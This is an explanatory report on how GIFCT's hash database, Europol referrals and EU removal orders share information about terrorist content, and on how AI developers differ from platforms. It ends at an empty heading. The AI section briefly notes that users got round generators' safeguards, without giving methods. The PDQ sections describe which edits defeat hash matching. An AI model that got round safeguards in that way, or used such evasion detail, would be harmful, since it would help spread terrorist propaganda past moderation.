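# Sharing information on terrorist content between governments, technology platforms and AI developers

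## What is shared, between whom, and how did it begin?

Since the mid-2010s, technology companies and public authorities have shared information about terrorist content, which is material that promotes, depicts or gives instructions for terrorist violence. Examples include an execution video, a bomb-making manual and an attacker's own livestream. They do this because supporters of a terrorist group post the same video on many services, and a service that deletes its copy has no way of knowing about the others. Companies work together on the problem mainly through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that four of them founded in 2017. It had 44 member companies by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, joined in 2025, as did TikTok, Roblox and four others.

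Governments are not members, but they contact the companies through their own channels. Companies sometimes contact governments too, usually about a person rather than a video.

### What travels, and in which direction

The basic unit that companies share is the hash, a short string of numbers computed from a file that lets another company recognise the file without receiving it. GIFCT runs a shared database to which members add hashes of images, videos and PDF documents, links to pages that host such material, and labels that describe it. The process involves no user data, and each company decides under its own rules what to do when it finds a match.

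Companies also send one another incident alerts, which warn that an attack is under way or has just happened and that footage of it may be spreading. GIFCT's procedure for this is the Incident Response Framework, which it activated 14 times in 2025. Threat indicators are a looser category that includes any information pointing to terrorist activity, such as an account name, a slogan or a pattern of behaviour. Companies are still working out how to exchange them. One of GIFCT's newer working groups, the Signals Community of Practice, works on audio material, rules for sharing links and the mapping of users' journeys. GIFCT describes the group's aim as "moving beyond hashing".

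Public authorities alert companies to terrorist content mainly through referrals and removal orders. A referral asks a platform to review a piece of content under the platform's own rules, and the platform may decline to act. A removal order legally requires the platform to take the content down. In 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, and the authorities of the member states assessed 81,862 pieces of terrorism-related content and sent 61,412 referrals to 99 hosting companies, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026).

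Companies also give information to governments. When a company thinks a user may commit violence, it can tell the police about the account and what the user wrote there. The police can also demand data about a user through legal process. In both cases, the police receive a name, an account or a conversation, all of which the designers of the hash database left out.

GIFCT's *FAQs* state that governments do not have access to the database. Officials sit on GIFCT's advisory committee and in its working groups, and they are in contact with it during an attack, but an authority that wants a video removed has to approach each platform that hosts it.

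| Channel | Direction | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's hash-sharing database | Company to company | Hashes, links, labels |
| GIFCT's Incident Response Framework | Company to company, in contact with governments | Incident alerts, hashes of the attacker's footage |
| Working groups and contact between safety teams | Company to company | Threat indicators |
| EU Crisis Protocol | Between governments and companies | Incident alerts |
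| Referral | Government to company | A link to content, with a request to review it |
| Removal order | Government to company | A link to content, with a binding instruction |
| Report to the police, or answer to a legal demand | Company to government | Data about a user |

### Why terrorist content is hard to define

All of these channels work best when sender and receiver mean roughly the same thing by terrorism, but often they do not. States have never agreed on a worldwide definition. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 official definitions: 60 national and 4 intergovernmental definitions of terrorism, and 18 national definitions of violent extremism. The EU has no legal definition of violent extremism.

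A 2017 EU directive defines terrorist offences as certain serious crimes committed to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise a country's basic structures. But the directive sets only minimum rules, and national laws still differ. Europol describes the Com as a loose online network whose members, often without any clear cause, extort children, attack computer systems and in some groups commit arson, stabbings and murder. Several member states have treated some incidents from this network as terrorist offences, while other violent acts from it may have counted as ordinary crime or public order offences. Outside the EU, Canada listed two groups linked to the network, 764 and the Maniacs Murder Cult, as terrorist organisations in December 2025. The UK had listed the Maniacs Murder Cult that June. A recruitment video by the Maniacs Murder Cult therefore comes from a terrorist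 organisation under Canadian and UK law, but quite possibly not under Spanish law.

In 2017 the founders of GIFCT decided to use an existing list. They would share hashes only of images and videos that they had removed as terrorist content and that came from an entity on the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List. That list combines the names from all the Council's sanctions regimes, and in 2025 it held 684 individuals and 193 entities, by the UN's count. GIFCT's labels now refer to one part of it, the 1267 list, which is named after a 1999 resolution and covers the Islamic State, al-Qaida and their associates. Those on the 1267 list face an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries*, 2026). These sanctions had nothing to do with content moderation, but the UN's names gave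 the companies a baseline they could all accept without first having to agree on what terrorism is.

The list misses attackers who belong to no organisation. Anders Breivik released a 1,518-page document before he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Brenton Tarrant posted an essay before he attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, and Patrick Crusius posted a tract before he killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, later that year. In a review of its own criteria, GIFCT (2021) conceded that none of the three texts qualified for the database. The database took only images and video, while manifestos tend to circulate as PDFs. More fundamentally, no listed organisation had produced the texts. Yet they had consequences. Tarrant named Breivik's attack as an inspiration, and Tarrant was in turn cited by Crusius and by a teenager in Singapore whose planned attack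 the authorities foiled.

Sanctions lists also lag behind events, because a group is listed only after it has done something grave enough to draw international condemnation and the Council has acted on it. GNET (2021), the publication of GIFCT's academic research arm, concluded that even an unbiased list may produce a biased database, because it admits only those whom states have sanctioned or could sanction. The database's contents in mid-2021 fit this account. Of the roughly 320,000 images and videos behind the hashes, 93.3 per cent related to UN-listed entities and the other 6.7 per cent to three attacks, in Christchurch, in Halle in Germany and in Glendale, Arizona. Because the database's rules admit listed groups and a few named attacks, these shares are little evidence of where the danger lay.

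Who carries out attacks is a better indication of how much the gap matters. According to Europol, lone actors committed 12 of the 22 terrorist attacks completed in the EU in 2025. But a man who acts alone may still follow the Islamic State, in which case the list covers the videos he watched, even if it does not cover the one he made. Europol also found that some supporters of terrorist groups prefer home-made material to official propaganda because it is harder to detect and remove. It cites the case of a 31-year-old woman arrested in Spain in November 2025 on suspicion of working official jihadist footage into her own productions. It is unclear from the list whether such a video "comes from" the listed group.

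GIFCT has since loosened the rule. Its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), which covers the hash-sharing database (HSDB), sets out three ways a hash can qualify. The hashed content can be linked to a terrorist entity on the UN list, it can be made by a perpetrator or accomplice of an attack for which GIFCT activated its incident procedure, or it can meet behavioural criteria, which now cover attackers' manifestos and terrorist groups' branded publications. The wider rule covers Breivik's document. Applying it takes more judgement than checking a name against a list, because deciding that a text glorifies terrorism involves taking a view of someone's politics. Culliford (2021) reported that when GIFCT announced the expansion, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said it made transparency and accountability more necessary.

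### From the EU Internet Forum to an independent GIFCT

European governments started the process. On 3 December 2015, three weeks after the Islamic State's attacks in Paris, the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, which brought interior ministers and Europol together with Ask.fm, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. The forum involved no new law, and the European Commission's *EU Internet Forum* (2015) describes the goal as a "joint, voluntary approach" to harmful material online, though the commissioner in charge added that he wanted swift results. According to the Council of the EU's *EU Internet Forum* (2016), the participants agreed that government and industry needed effective ways to remove terrorist content promptly. The digital rights association EDRi complained that the Commission had not invited civil society to the launch.

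Referrals were the first of those mechanisms to be used on a significant scale. According to the European Commission's *EU Internet Forum*, published after the Forum's second high-level meeting, Europol's Internet Referral Unit had successfully referred nearly 20,000 pieces of content to more than 50 platforms by December 2016, when it was 18 months old. But each referral covers only one copy, and whoever posted the content can post it again.

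Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube responded by announcing a shared database of hashes on 5 December 2016 (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*). Industry presented the project to ministers in Brussels three days later. Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online* sets out cautious terms. The companies would begin with only the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos. Each would choose what to contribute, apply its own definition of terrorist content to any match and keep its own appeals process. They would share no personally identifiable information, and no match would lead to automatic removal. The sharing also began modestly, with Twitter saying it would share image hashes by hand, from time to time.

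On 26 June 2017 the same four companies founded GIFCT. In their joint announcement (Microsoft, 2017), they described the forum as building on the EU Internet Forum, the hash database, talks with the British and other governments, and recent meetings of the G7 and the European Council. Culliford also links its origin to European governments and the deadly attacks in Paris and Brussels. At this stage GIFCT was a consortium of the companies and had no organisation of its own.

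The Christchurch attack, which Tarrant livestreamed and which killed 51 people, led to changes at GIFCT. Two months later, on 15 May 2019, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and companies against terrorist and violent extremist content online. On 23 September, at an event alongside the UN General Assembly, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, who then chaired GIFCT, presented plans to relaunch it as an independent body with a mandate covering violent extremism as well as terrorism (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders’ Week*). It would be a non-profit under US law, with its own teams (GIFCT, *About*) and funding from the major technology companies (CNN, 2019). GIFCT began work as an independent body in 2020.

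The same September event produced a shared crisis response plan for governments and companies. Two weeks later, the EU Internet Forum devoted its annual meeting to its own EU Crisis Protocol, for responding quickly when terrorist content goes viral (Rucz, 2020, *EU Internet Forum adopts “Crisis Protocol” to prevent viral spread*). Governments had pressed for most of the arrangements made in these four years, but the companies kept control of the database.

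### How an AI developer differs from a platform

The people who built these tools designed them for platforms that host users' posts. A post has a web address, so an official can refer it to the platform. It is often open to the public, so a researcher or another company may find it. People also copy posts, and a hash of the first copy helps find the others.

An AI developer's model produces new material in response to one person's request, mostly in a private conversation. A newly generated poster has no earlier copy, so no database holds its hash, and Europol has nothing to refer to platforms until the user puts it online. The developer can see things that a platform rarely sees, such as the questions a user asked, the drafts the user rejected and the requests the model refused.

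In Europol's examples from 2025, terrorists and their sympathisers used image, audio and video generators to make propaganda, including deepfakes and memes. Much of the output was "awful but lawful", because developers train most tools not to create illegal content. Some users found ways round the safeguards and shared their methods. Once someone posts such a meme, it becomes ordinary platform content, and the information-sharing channels of 2015 to 2019 apply to it as far as they apply to any new content. Others used AI applications for preliminary research into attacks. That research may never be posted, and the only trace of it outside the user's devices may be a conversation on the developer's servers.

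GIFCT's *Membership* page lists AI with social media, file sharing and gaming, and offers all of them the same hash database and incident alerts. AI developers and platforms do overlap in places. Google, Meta and Microsoft develop models and run platforms, and a user who uploads an old propaganda image to a chatbot gives the developer a file that a hash could match. However, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, in which case the developer sees neither the question nor the answer.

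## How does a shared database of hashes work?

GIFCT's database supports two kinds of hash, cryptographic and perceptual. The kind a company looks for affects whether it recognises an old propaganda image that a user uploads.

### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, depends on every bit of the file. Identical files always produce the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. A supporter who saves a poster in a new format, or uploads it to a service that compresses pictures, creates a file that no longer matches the old hash. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, writes in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that cryptographic hashes have very high precision but low recall. A match is almost certainly right, but the hash finds few of the copies in circulation. Thorley adds that these hashes are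 quick to compute and take up little space.

A perceptual hash is calculated from how a picture looks. Pictures that look alike have nearly identical hashes, so the company searches for any hash close to one on the list. This finds more copies than exact matching does, but it takes more computing power and produces some false matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which police and companies use mainly against images of child sexual abuse, is a perceptual hash that requires a licence agreement. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced two more that anyone can inspect and use, PDQ for images and TMK+PDQF for video. GIFCT's database uses both.

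### How PDQ turns an image into 256 bits

Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, a technology co-operative's guide to hashing, sets out the steps of the PDQ algorithm:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
2. Blur it and shrink it again, to 64 by 64 pixels.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid of pixels as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 broad patterns, each with a number for its strength.
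4. Find the median of those 256 numbers. Write 1 for every number above the median and 0 for every other number.

PDQ turns an image into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. It first discards the colour and then the fine detail, which a viewer would hardly miss and where compression does most of its damage. Each bit then records whether one of 256 patterns in the image is stronger or weaker than the median. Raising the contrast multiplies the strength of every pattern by roughly the same factor, so their order and the bits stay the same. A nearly blank image has no patterns worth comparing, so PDQ gives it a low quality score and the company can leave it out.

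To compare two hashes, a program counts the positions at which they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, the eight-bit strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and last positions, so their distance is 2. Two unrelated images should agree on about half of their 256 bits by chance, giving a distance of around 128. PDQ's makers report that a distance of 30 or less is a good sign of a match, but they leave the choice of limit to whoever runs the system. Software documentation on pkg.go.dev quotes a limit of 31 from PDQ's own instructions. In practice the two limits are the same, because distances between good-quality hashes are even. Cutting at the median gives each of these hashes as many ones as zeros, so for every bit that changes from 1 to 0, another must change from 0 to 1.

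Suppose a company has hashed an Islamic State poster. A supporter recompresses the file and posts it elsewhere. The new hash differs from the old one in 12 bits, which is below the threshold of 30, so the copy matches. Another supporter crops the poster, tilts it and pastes a large logo over one corner. This hash differs in 90 bits, so the copy does not match, although anyone who had seen the original would recognise it.

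Ninety is still well below 128, so the hash still reflects some of the resemblance. The company could catch the edited poster by raising its threshold to 90, but it would then get far too many false matches. If the hashes of unrelated images behave like random strings with equal numbers of ones and zeros, more than a third of all innocent uploads would match something on a list of 300,000 images by chance. At a threshold of 30, chance matches practically never happen, and the remaining false matches come from images that look alike.

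*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) tested how much an image can change before PDQ stops matching it to the original. The researchers, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, took 225,887 images that police had seized in child abuse investigations, altered each one in several ways and measured how much its hash changed.

| Change to the image | Result at a threshold of 30 |
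|---|---|
| New file format | 99.96 per cent matched |
| Reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side | Almost all matched |
| A word added in one corner | The great majority matched |
| An opaque logo added in one corner | Just over half did not match |
| Reduced to 32 pixels on the longer side | Unreliable |
| A slight crop, of less than 5 per cent | Typically no match |
| Rotation by more than about 5 degrees | Typically no match |

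PDQ can also produce extra hashes for turned and mirrored versions of an image. Even with these, the closest hash of a cropped image was about 57 bits away on average, so a company would have to set its threshold near 60 to benefit, which would produce more false matches. Dalins and colleagues concluded that PDQ is robust for images that nobody has altered to evade it, but supporters of terrorist groups often do try to evade it. The usual remedy is to hash each altered copy as it turns up, which is largely why the database holds many more hashes than pictures.

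### Video and documents

To hash a video, TMK+PDQF resamples it to 15 frames a second, describes each frame with a version of PDQ that skips the final rounding to ones and zeros, and combines the descriptions into averages that preserve some information about timing. The resulting file is 258 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for a PDQ hash. To save time, a program first compares only one kilobyte from each file, which holds a plain average of all the frames. If the two averages score at least 0.7 for similarity, the program compares the timing information, and the videos match if that score is also at least 0.7.

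The Australian team also tested this on 3,366 videos. Lowering the quality, changing the format or halving the picture size made little difference. Cropping away more than a fifth of the picture made a match unlikely. Adding a five-second title screen at the start often did too, even though every frame of the original was still there. Meta has since released a simpler method, vPDQ, which compares two videos by how many similar frames they share. It should cope better with an added title or with a short clip inside a longer video.

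For PDFs, GIFCT's process extracts the text and applies an algorithm called TLSH, which gives similar texts similar hashes. Because the hash depends only on the text, a manifesto with a new cover or a different typeface can still match. Thorley wrote in 2023 that audio remained a gap, which matters for chants, sermons and songs that supporters share without images or video.

### From one company to another

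For example, a moderator at company A might find an execution video made by the Islamic State. The company computes the video's hash and checks that the video meets GIFCT's inclusion rules. It then adds the hash to the database, with labels for the kind of content and the group behind it, without sharing the video itself.

Some days later, a user uploads a recompressed copy to company B. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, company B's system hashes the upload, finds the match in the database and flags the video for human review. A moderator looks at company B's own copy and confirms that it is the same video. Company B then decides what to do under its own rules and can record in the database whether it agrees with company A's labels.

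A hash does not automatically trigger removal, and members can choose which hashes to check against. A company that bans graphic violence but tolerates political extremism could use the hashes' labels to select those that fit its policy. Each company also decides how much human review a match receives.

The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, finds this far too loose. Its *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* quotes a case study of JustPaste.it, a small text-sharing site that uses the database, which confirmed that a company that finds a match need not act on it or report it to anyone. The group calls this disturbing. But companies with very different rules would be unlikely to join a scheme that bound them to one another's judgements. The lack of a reporting requirement is harder to defend, because without reports GIFCT cannot say how many matches the database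 has produced or what companies did about them.

Company A shares no user data with the hash. It computes the hash from the file alone, with no link to the account that posted the video or the platform where it appeared, and GIFCT stores neither the content nor personal information about users. GIFCT also says that nobody can practically rebuild a picture from its hash, though Thorley acknowledged signs that AI systems could partly reverse some hashing algorithms. A PDQ hash holds far less information than a photograph, so any reconstruction would be mostly guesswork. It would not reveal who posted the picture, but Thorley counted the people who appear in the content among those whose privacy needs protecting.

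Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. GIFCT (2022) withdrew access from five companies that had used it since its early days without becoming members. In 2025, 23 members had connected to the database or were connecting to it. Nearly all of them are services that host users' posts or files, and Anthropic is not among them. GIFCT can now create hashes too.

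### What the database holds

The inclusion rules started with the UN list and have since widened. GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019, after the Christchurch attack. In 2022 it added attackers' manifestos and links to pages that host qualifying material. The links come from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation set up with UN support that helps platforms deal with terrorist content. GIFCT planned to start hashing terrorist groups' branded magazines and other publications in 2023.

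At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. A distinct item is a cluster of copies that look identical or nearly identical to the human eye. The number of texts was also about 200 in 2022, so the decision to admit manifestos and magazines has so far had little effect on what the database contains.

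About 92 per cent of the hashes carry a label for the behaviour the content involves. The shares below are of these labelled hashes, and the definitions are GIFCT's from 2022.

| Label | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | Praise or celebration of an attack after the event | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence | Murder, torture or serious injury of defenceless people | 16.02% |
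| Recruitment and instruction | Attempts to recruit followers or give them practical guidance | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threat | A public threat of specific, imminent violence against civilians or civilian infrastructure | 2.07% |

The company that adds a hash chooses its label, and GIFCT accepts that experts at different companies may label the same thing differently, so the table is a rough guide. Still, the share labelled as glorification is too large for these differences to explain. Most of what companies share is propaganda about past attacks, and bomb-making manuals and similar instructions make up at most a small part of it.

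About 13 per cent of the hashes also carry the name of a particular attack. The largest group, 119,764 hashes, relates to one killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022, which the attackers filmed. The Christchurch attack accounts for 90,772 hashes, and the livestreamed shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, for three. These numbers depend on how many altered copies people made and how many of those the companies hashed, so they are a poor measure of almost anything else. They also fall when hashes are removed from the database. In late 2022 the Udaipur label covered some 216,000 hashes, about a tenth of the 2.1 million in the database, and almost half of the Udaipur hashes have since been removed.

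The totals for the whole database are also hard to interpret. In 2024, members removed hashes they no longer needed and the total fell slightly, while the number of distinct items rose by 38,000 (GIFCT, 2025). In 2025, the database grew by about 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. The counts of distinct items suggest that 2024 was the better year for finding new material, although the hash totals alone would suggest 2025. Even the counts of distinct items don't show how many new items replaced deleted ones.

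Tech Against Terrorism keeps a separate list, built from an archive of terrorist content that it has verified. The archive holds 53,990 files, which the organisation says have enabled it to hash 213,512 pieces of content. GIFCT's database has about eleven times as many hashes. It has less than eight times as many distinct items as the archive has files, but this comparison is loose because two archived files may be near copies of each other. To judge which list would catch more of what supporters are posting this week, one would need to know how recent the entries are and how much the lists overlap, which these ratios do not show.

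Tech Against Terrorism's list is much smaller than those for child sexual abuse material, which often contain millions of hashes. The organisation attributes the difference between the two fields partly to decades of law and investment in tackling child sexual abuse material, and partly to the nature of terrorist material. Terrorist groups release content irregularly and through channels they control, and much of it is terrorist content only in certain contexts, so someone has to check each file.

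There is little evidence on how accurate GIFCT's entries are. Members can mark whether they agree with a hash and its labels, and most who give this feedback agree. But at the end of 2025, only about 2 per cent of hashes (roughly 48,000 of 2.4 million) had any feedback. These hashes are not a random sample, because members comment only when they find a match and choose to respond. Their agreement therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other 98 per cent.

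The most substantial outside review came in 2024 from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. START led a working group of member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the group was to meet about five times to examine the inclusion rules and look for gaps. START's report covered how members use the database and how effective it is, and GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out its recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. The review also drew attention to barriers that keep members from giving feedback. There has been little visible progress on feedback, since the share of hashes that had any was about 2 per cent both before 2025 began and when it ended.

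### What hashing misses

Hash matching can only find material that a company has already identified. A new video can spread freely until someone recognises it, hashes it and adds the hash to the database. Companies therefore have to detect new material by other means, such as classifiers (programs that estimate whether a text, image or video belongs to a category), user reports and their own investigators.

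The Australian results suggest that the database deals well with changes that happen by accident as a file passes between services, but badly with a crop or a slight tilt, which anyone can make on a phone in a few seconds. Once a company finds and hashes an altered copy, that copy will match the next time, but making a new one takes much less time than finding it.

Text is even harder to match, because a hash captures one particular wording and supporters can say the same thing in many ways. TLSH can recognise a manifesto after light editing, but not a translation, which shares hardly any words with the original. The process also starts from PDFs, so it does not cover a passage pasted into a post or a five-word slogan.

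A hash also does not capture what a picture means. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* that the technique measures the similarity of images, not of the things they depict. Photographs of the same flag from different angles will probably not match, while pictures of different things may match if their layouts are similar.

An exact match can also mislead. A television report may show part of an attacker's video, and a human rights group may keep all of it as evidence of a crime. The frames are the same as in a supporter's upload, so they produce the same hashes. Those hashes keep the label "glorification", which describes the video as company A first found it. Company B's moderator has to look at the caption, the commentary and the account to tell a journalist from a supporter, because the hash contains none of these.

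## How do governments tell platforms about terrorist content?

A police notice provides some of the context that a hash leaves out. It links to the post, so a moderator can see the caption and the account, and usually gives an officer's reasons for thinking the content is illegal. A platform can decline a referral but must obey a removal order. Since mid-2023, EU authorities have sent about 55 referrals for every removal order.

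### Referrals from police units

British police set up the first unit of this kind, the Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit (CTIRU), in 2010. It sits within the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *#JusticeTogether Week*. Its case officers look for material that breaches the Terrorism Act 2006, according to VOX-Pol's *Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit (CTIRU)*. The act makes it a crime to encourage terrorism or distribute terrorist publications.

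Some of the officers' leads come from the public, who report posts. Officers also search the internet every day, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Together, We're Tackling Online Terrorism*. An officer assesses the material and, if it seems to break the law, asks the platform to remove it. The officer may also try to identify whoever posted it, because the unit investigates people as well as content.

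The unit received over 11,000 reports in 2024, many of them from the public. Counter Terrorism Policing calls these reports "referrals", but they are not notices that the unit sent to platforms. Few of those notices are open to inspection. Open Rights Group's *Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit* found only about 19 in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, so outsiders have had little chance to judge the officers' assessments.

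Europol's EU Internet Referral Unit began work in July 2015. Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025) describes its procedure. The unit monitors public online material. When an expert finds a suspicious item, they check by hand whether it amounts to one of three offences in the EU's 2017 directive: publicly provoking a terrorist offence, recruiting for terrorism, or providing training and instruction. The item goes into Check-the-Web, an electronic library of propaganda that police in the member states can consult. The unit then sends the platform the link and the expert's assessment, and asks it to review the content.

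The officer considers whether the post is a crime, while the moderator considers whether it breaks the company's rules. Depending on how strict those rules are, the company may remove a post that no court would punish or leave up one that the officer considers criminal.

In 2023 the unit gave priority to three jihadist groups, the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, and especially to their official media outlets and anything they released around an attack. On the far right, it gave priority to groups that a member state had banned and to material connected with attacks. Lists of banned groups therefore influence what the police look for, much as the UN list influences what goes into GIFCT's database, although the national lists include far-right groups that the UN has never sanctioned.

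Before sending a referral, investigators also check whether it would interfere with another force's investigation, which is known as deconfliction. If police in one country are watching an account to find out who runs it, a referral from another country could lead the platform to remove the evidence. Investigators from 13 countries made these checks before Europol's largest joint campaign of referrals against audio propaganda. According to World Border Security Congress' *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda*, they referred 17,298 links on 40 platforms, which led to more than 1,100 hours of audio. GIFCT's members cannot yet exchange hashes of audio, but a link can point to any kind of file.

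Some of these campaigns focus on a single company, as one did with TikTok in September 2023. Afterwards, Europol and the company discuss how terrorists are misusing the service and how the company might detect them. The company learns about patterns this way, which are more useful against new material than a list of links to old posts.

Large platforms have long found most terrorist accounts without help from the police. According to Open Rights Group, governments worldwide reported 5,929 accounts to Twitter for breaking its rules in the second half of 2016, while Twitter suspended 376,890 for promoting terrorism. A small file-sharing site with no investigators probably benefits more from a referral.

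### Removal orders in the EU

Since 7 June 2022, Regulation (EU) 2021/784 has let an authority in any member state order a hosting service to remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. The regulation covers any hosting service that offers its services in the EU, even if it has no office there.

Each EU member state chooses who may issue orders. By the end of 2023, 23 of the 27 had done so, according to the European Commission. In Germany the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) can issue them, and in Ireland the national police can. Courts rarely have this role, according to a January 2026 report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The report drew on interviews with 62 experts, including police officers, regulators and company staff.

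An order can cover content that incites, solicits or threatens a terrorist offence, or that gives instructions for one, but not material that people share for journalism, education, art or research. FRA's interviewees had most trouble with "glorification", which the regulation treats as a form of incitement, because it is hard to distinguish glorifying an attack from holding a radical opinion. Three-quarters of the labelled hashes in GIFCT's database are also labelled as glorification. The companies define the term differently from the regulation, but applying either definition requires the same kind of judgement.

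An authority that has never sent a company an order must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending one. Once the company receives the order, it can delay only if it cannot comply for reasons outside its control, or if the order contains an obvious error or too little information to carry out. It cannot delay because it disagrees that the content is terrorist. FRA found that small companies in particular are likely to defer to the authority's view.

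Most checks on a removal order take place after the content has been taken down. If the French police order a company with its headquarters in Ireland to remove a video, they must send a copy of the order to the Irish authority. The authority has 72 hours to decide whether to examine the order and whether it seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. The company or the person who posted the video can also request a review within 48 hours, and the authority must then answer within 72 hours. If the authority finds such a breach, the order lapses and the company has to restore the video. Either of them can also challenge the order in the French courts. The video stays offline in the meantime, and the delay matters a good deal if the video is timely, such as a news report from the previous night.

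Member states set the penalties for disobedience. A company that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If a company receives two orders within 12 months, an authority can declare it "exposed to terrorist content", and it must then take specific measures against such content. The company chooses the measures, which might include new technical tools for finding the content. The authority cannot insist on automated tools, but hash matching is an obvious candidate. Some of FRA's interviewees feared that companies would remove too much lawful content to avoid the label.

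Authorities send removal orders to companies through PERCI, a system that Europol launched on 3 July 2023. The name is a French abbreviation for a European platform for removing illegal content from the internet. Authorities also use it to send companies referrals and to pass copies of cross-border orders to the country that may review them, as FRA describes. Because police in many countries use the same system, they can more easily avoid sending the same notice twice or spoiling one another's investigations. The regulation also requires companies to tell the authorities about terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life.

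### How many referrals and orders there are

The most recent figures for the whole EU come from a European Commission evaluation of November 2026. The Commission counted more than 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). The German figures for 2025 and the earlier German referral figures come from heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). The German figures for removal orders in 2023 and 2024 come from *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025) by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

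| Authorities | Period | Referrals | Removal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | July 2023 to October 2026 | Almost 190,000 | More than 3,400 |
| EU member states, through PERCI | July to December 2023 | 35,164 | 329 |
| Germany | 2023 | 7,240 | 249 |
| Germany | 2024 | 17,045 | 482 |
| Germany | 2025 | About 29,792 | 245 |

EU authorities sent about 55 removal orders a month in the second half of 2023 and have averaged about 90 a month since then. Referrals fell over the same period, from roughly 5,900 a month to 4,600. Countries use the regulation unevenly. Germany issued 727 orders in 2024 and 2025, about a fifth of the EU total for the entire 40 months. The Irish police issued one in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. The supply of terrorist content seems unlikely to differ that much between the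 two countries, so the gap probably depends more on how many people each police force assigns to the work and whether it prefers removal orders or referrals.

In Germany, by contrast, the number of orders halved between 2024 and 2025, while the number of non-binding requests (referrals) rose by three-quarters. One explanation from FRA's interviewees is that many authorities find referrals quicker and more practical. But the German requests also cover other kinds of criminal content, so the rise may have little to do with terrorism.

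Companies complied with more than 90 per cent of the non-binding German requests in 2025. Across the EU, they had taken content down after 92 per cent of removal orders as of April 2025, so binding orders do not clearly get more content removed. Police may mainly refer clear-cut cases that any platform would delete. Some companies may also comply because they expect an order if they refuse, which would make referrals less voluntary than they look on paper. Several interviewees raised this concern with FRA. Referrals also lack the review procedures that come with orders.

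In 2025, the BKA issued 245 orders and received six objections, all of which succeeded. Six cases are too few to give an error rate, and people presumably object when they have a strong case. Still, the BKA made mistakes, and nobody knows how many of the other 239 orders would have failed if someone had objected.

Fines are a more distant threat. In 2025, authorities in other countries sent 28 orders to hosting companies in Germany, 24 of them to one company. By then the Bundesnetzagentur had opened proceedings against that company that could lead to a fine, because it believed the company was doing too little about terrorist content.

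### Alerts from Tech Against Terrorism

Platforms can also receive alerts from Tech Against Terrorism, a non-governmental organisation that runs the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP). It built TCAP with funding from the Canadian government and began sending alerts in 2020. Like referrals, the alerts are not binding.

Analysts and automated tools search the places where terrorist groups publish, such as their websites and messaging channels, for links to copies on other services. An analyst then verifies that the material comes from a group or person covered by the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which bases its scope mainly on the official terrorist lists of democratic governments and international bodies. TCAP alerts the company that hosts the copy and names the group behind it. The company decides what to do, and TCAP later checks whether the link still works.

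The files also go into the archive that Tech Against Terrorism uses to produce its own hash list. The organisation compiles the list using both human review and machine-learning classifiers.

For a small company, a TCAP alert has some advantages over a police referral. It provides specialist knowledge that the company lacks, and it doesn't come from an officer who could follow it with an order. But governments paid for TCAP's development, and their lists of terrorist groups largely define what it covers. A group that no government has listed can therefore be as hard to fit into TCAP as into the UN-based part of GIFCT's rules.

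### Regulators in the UK and Australia

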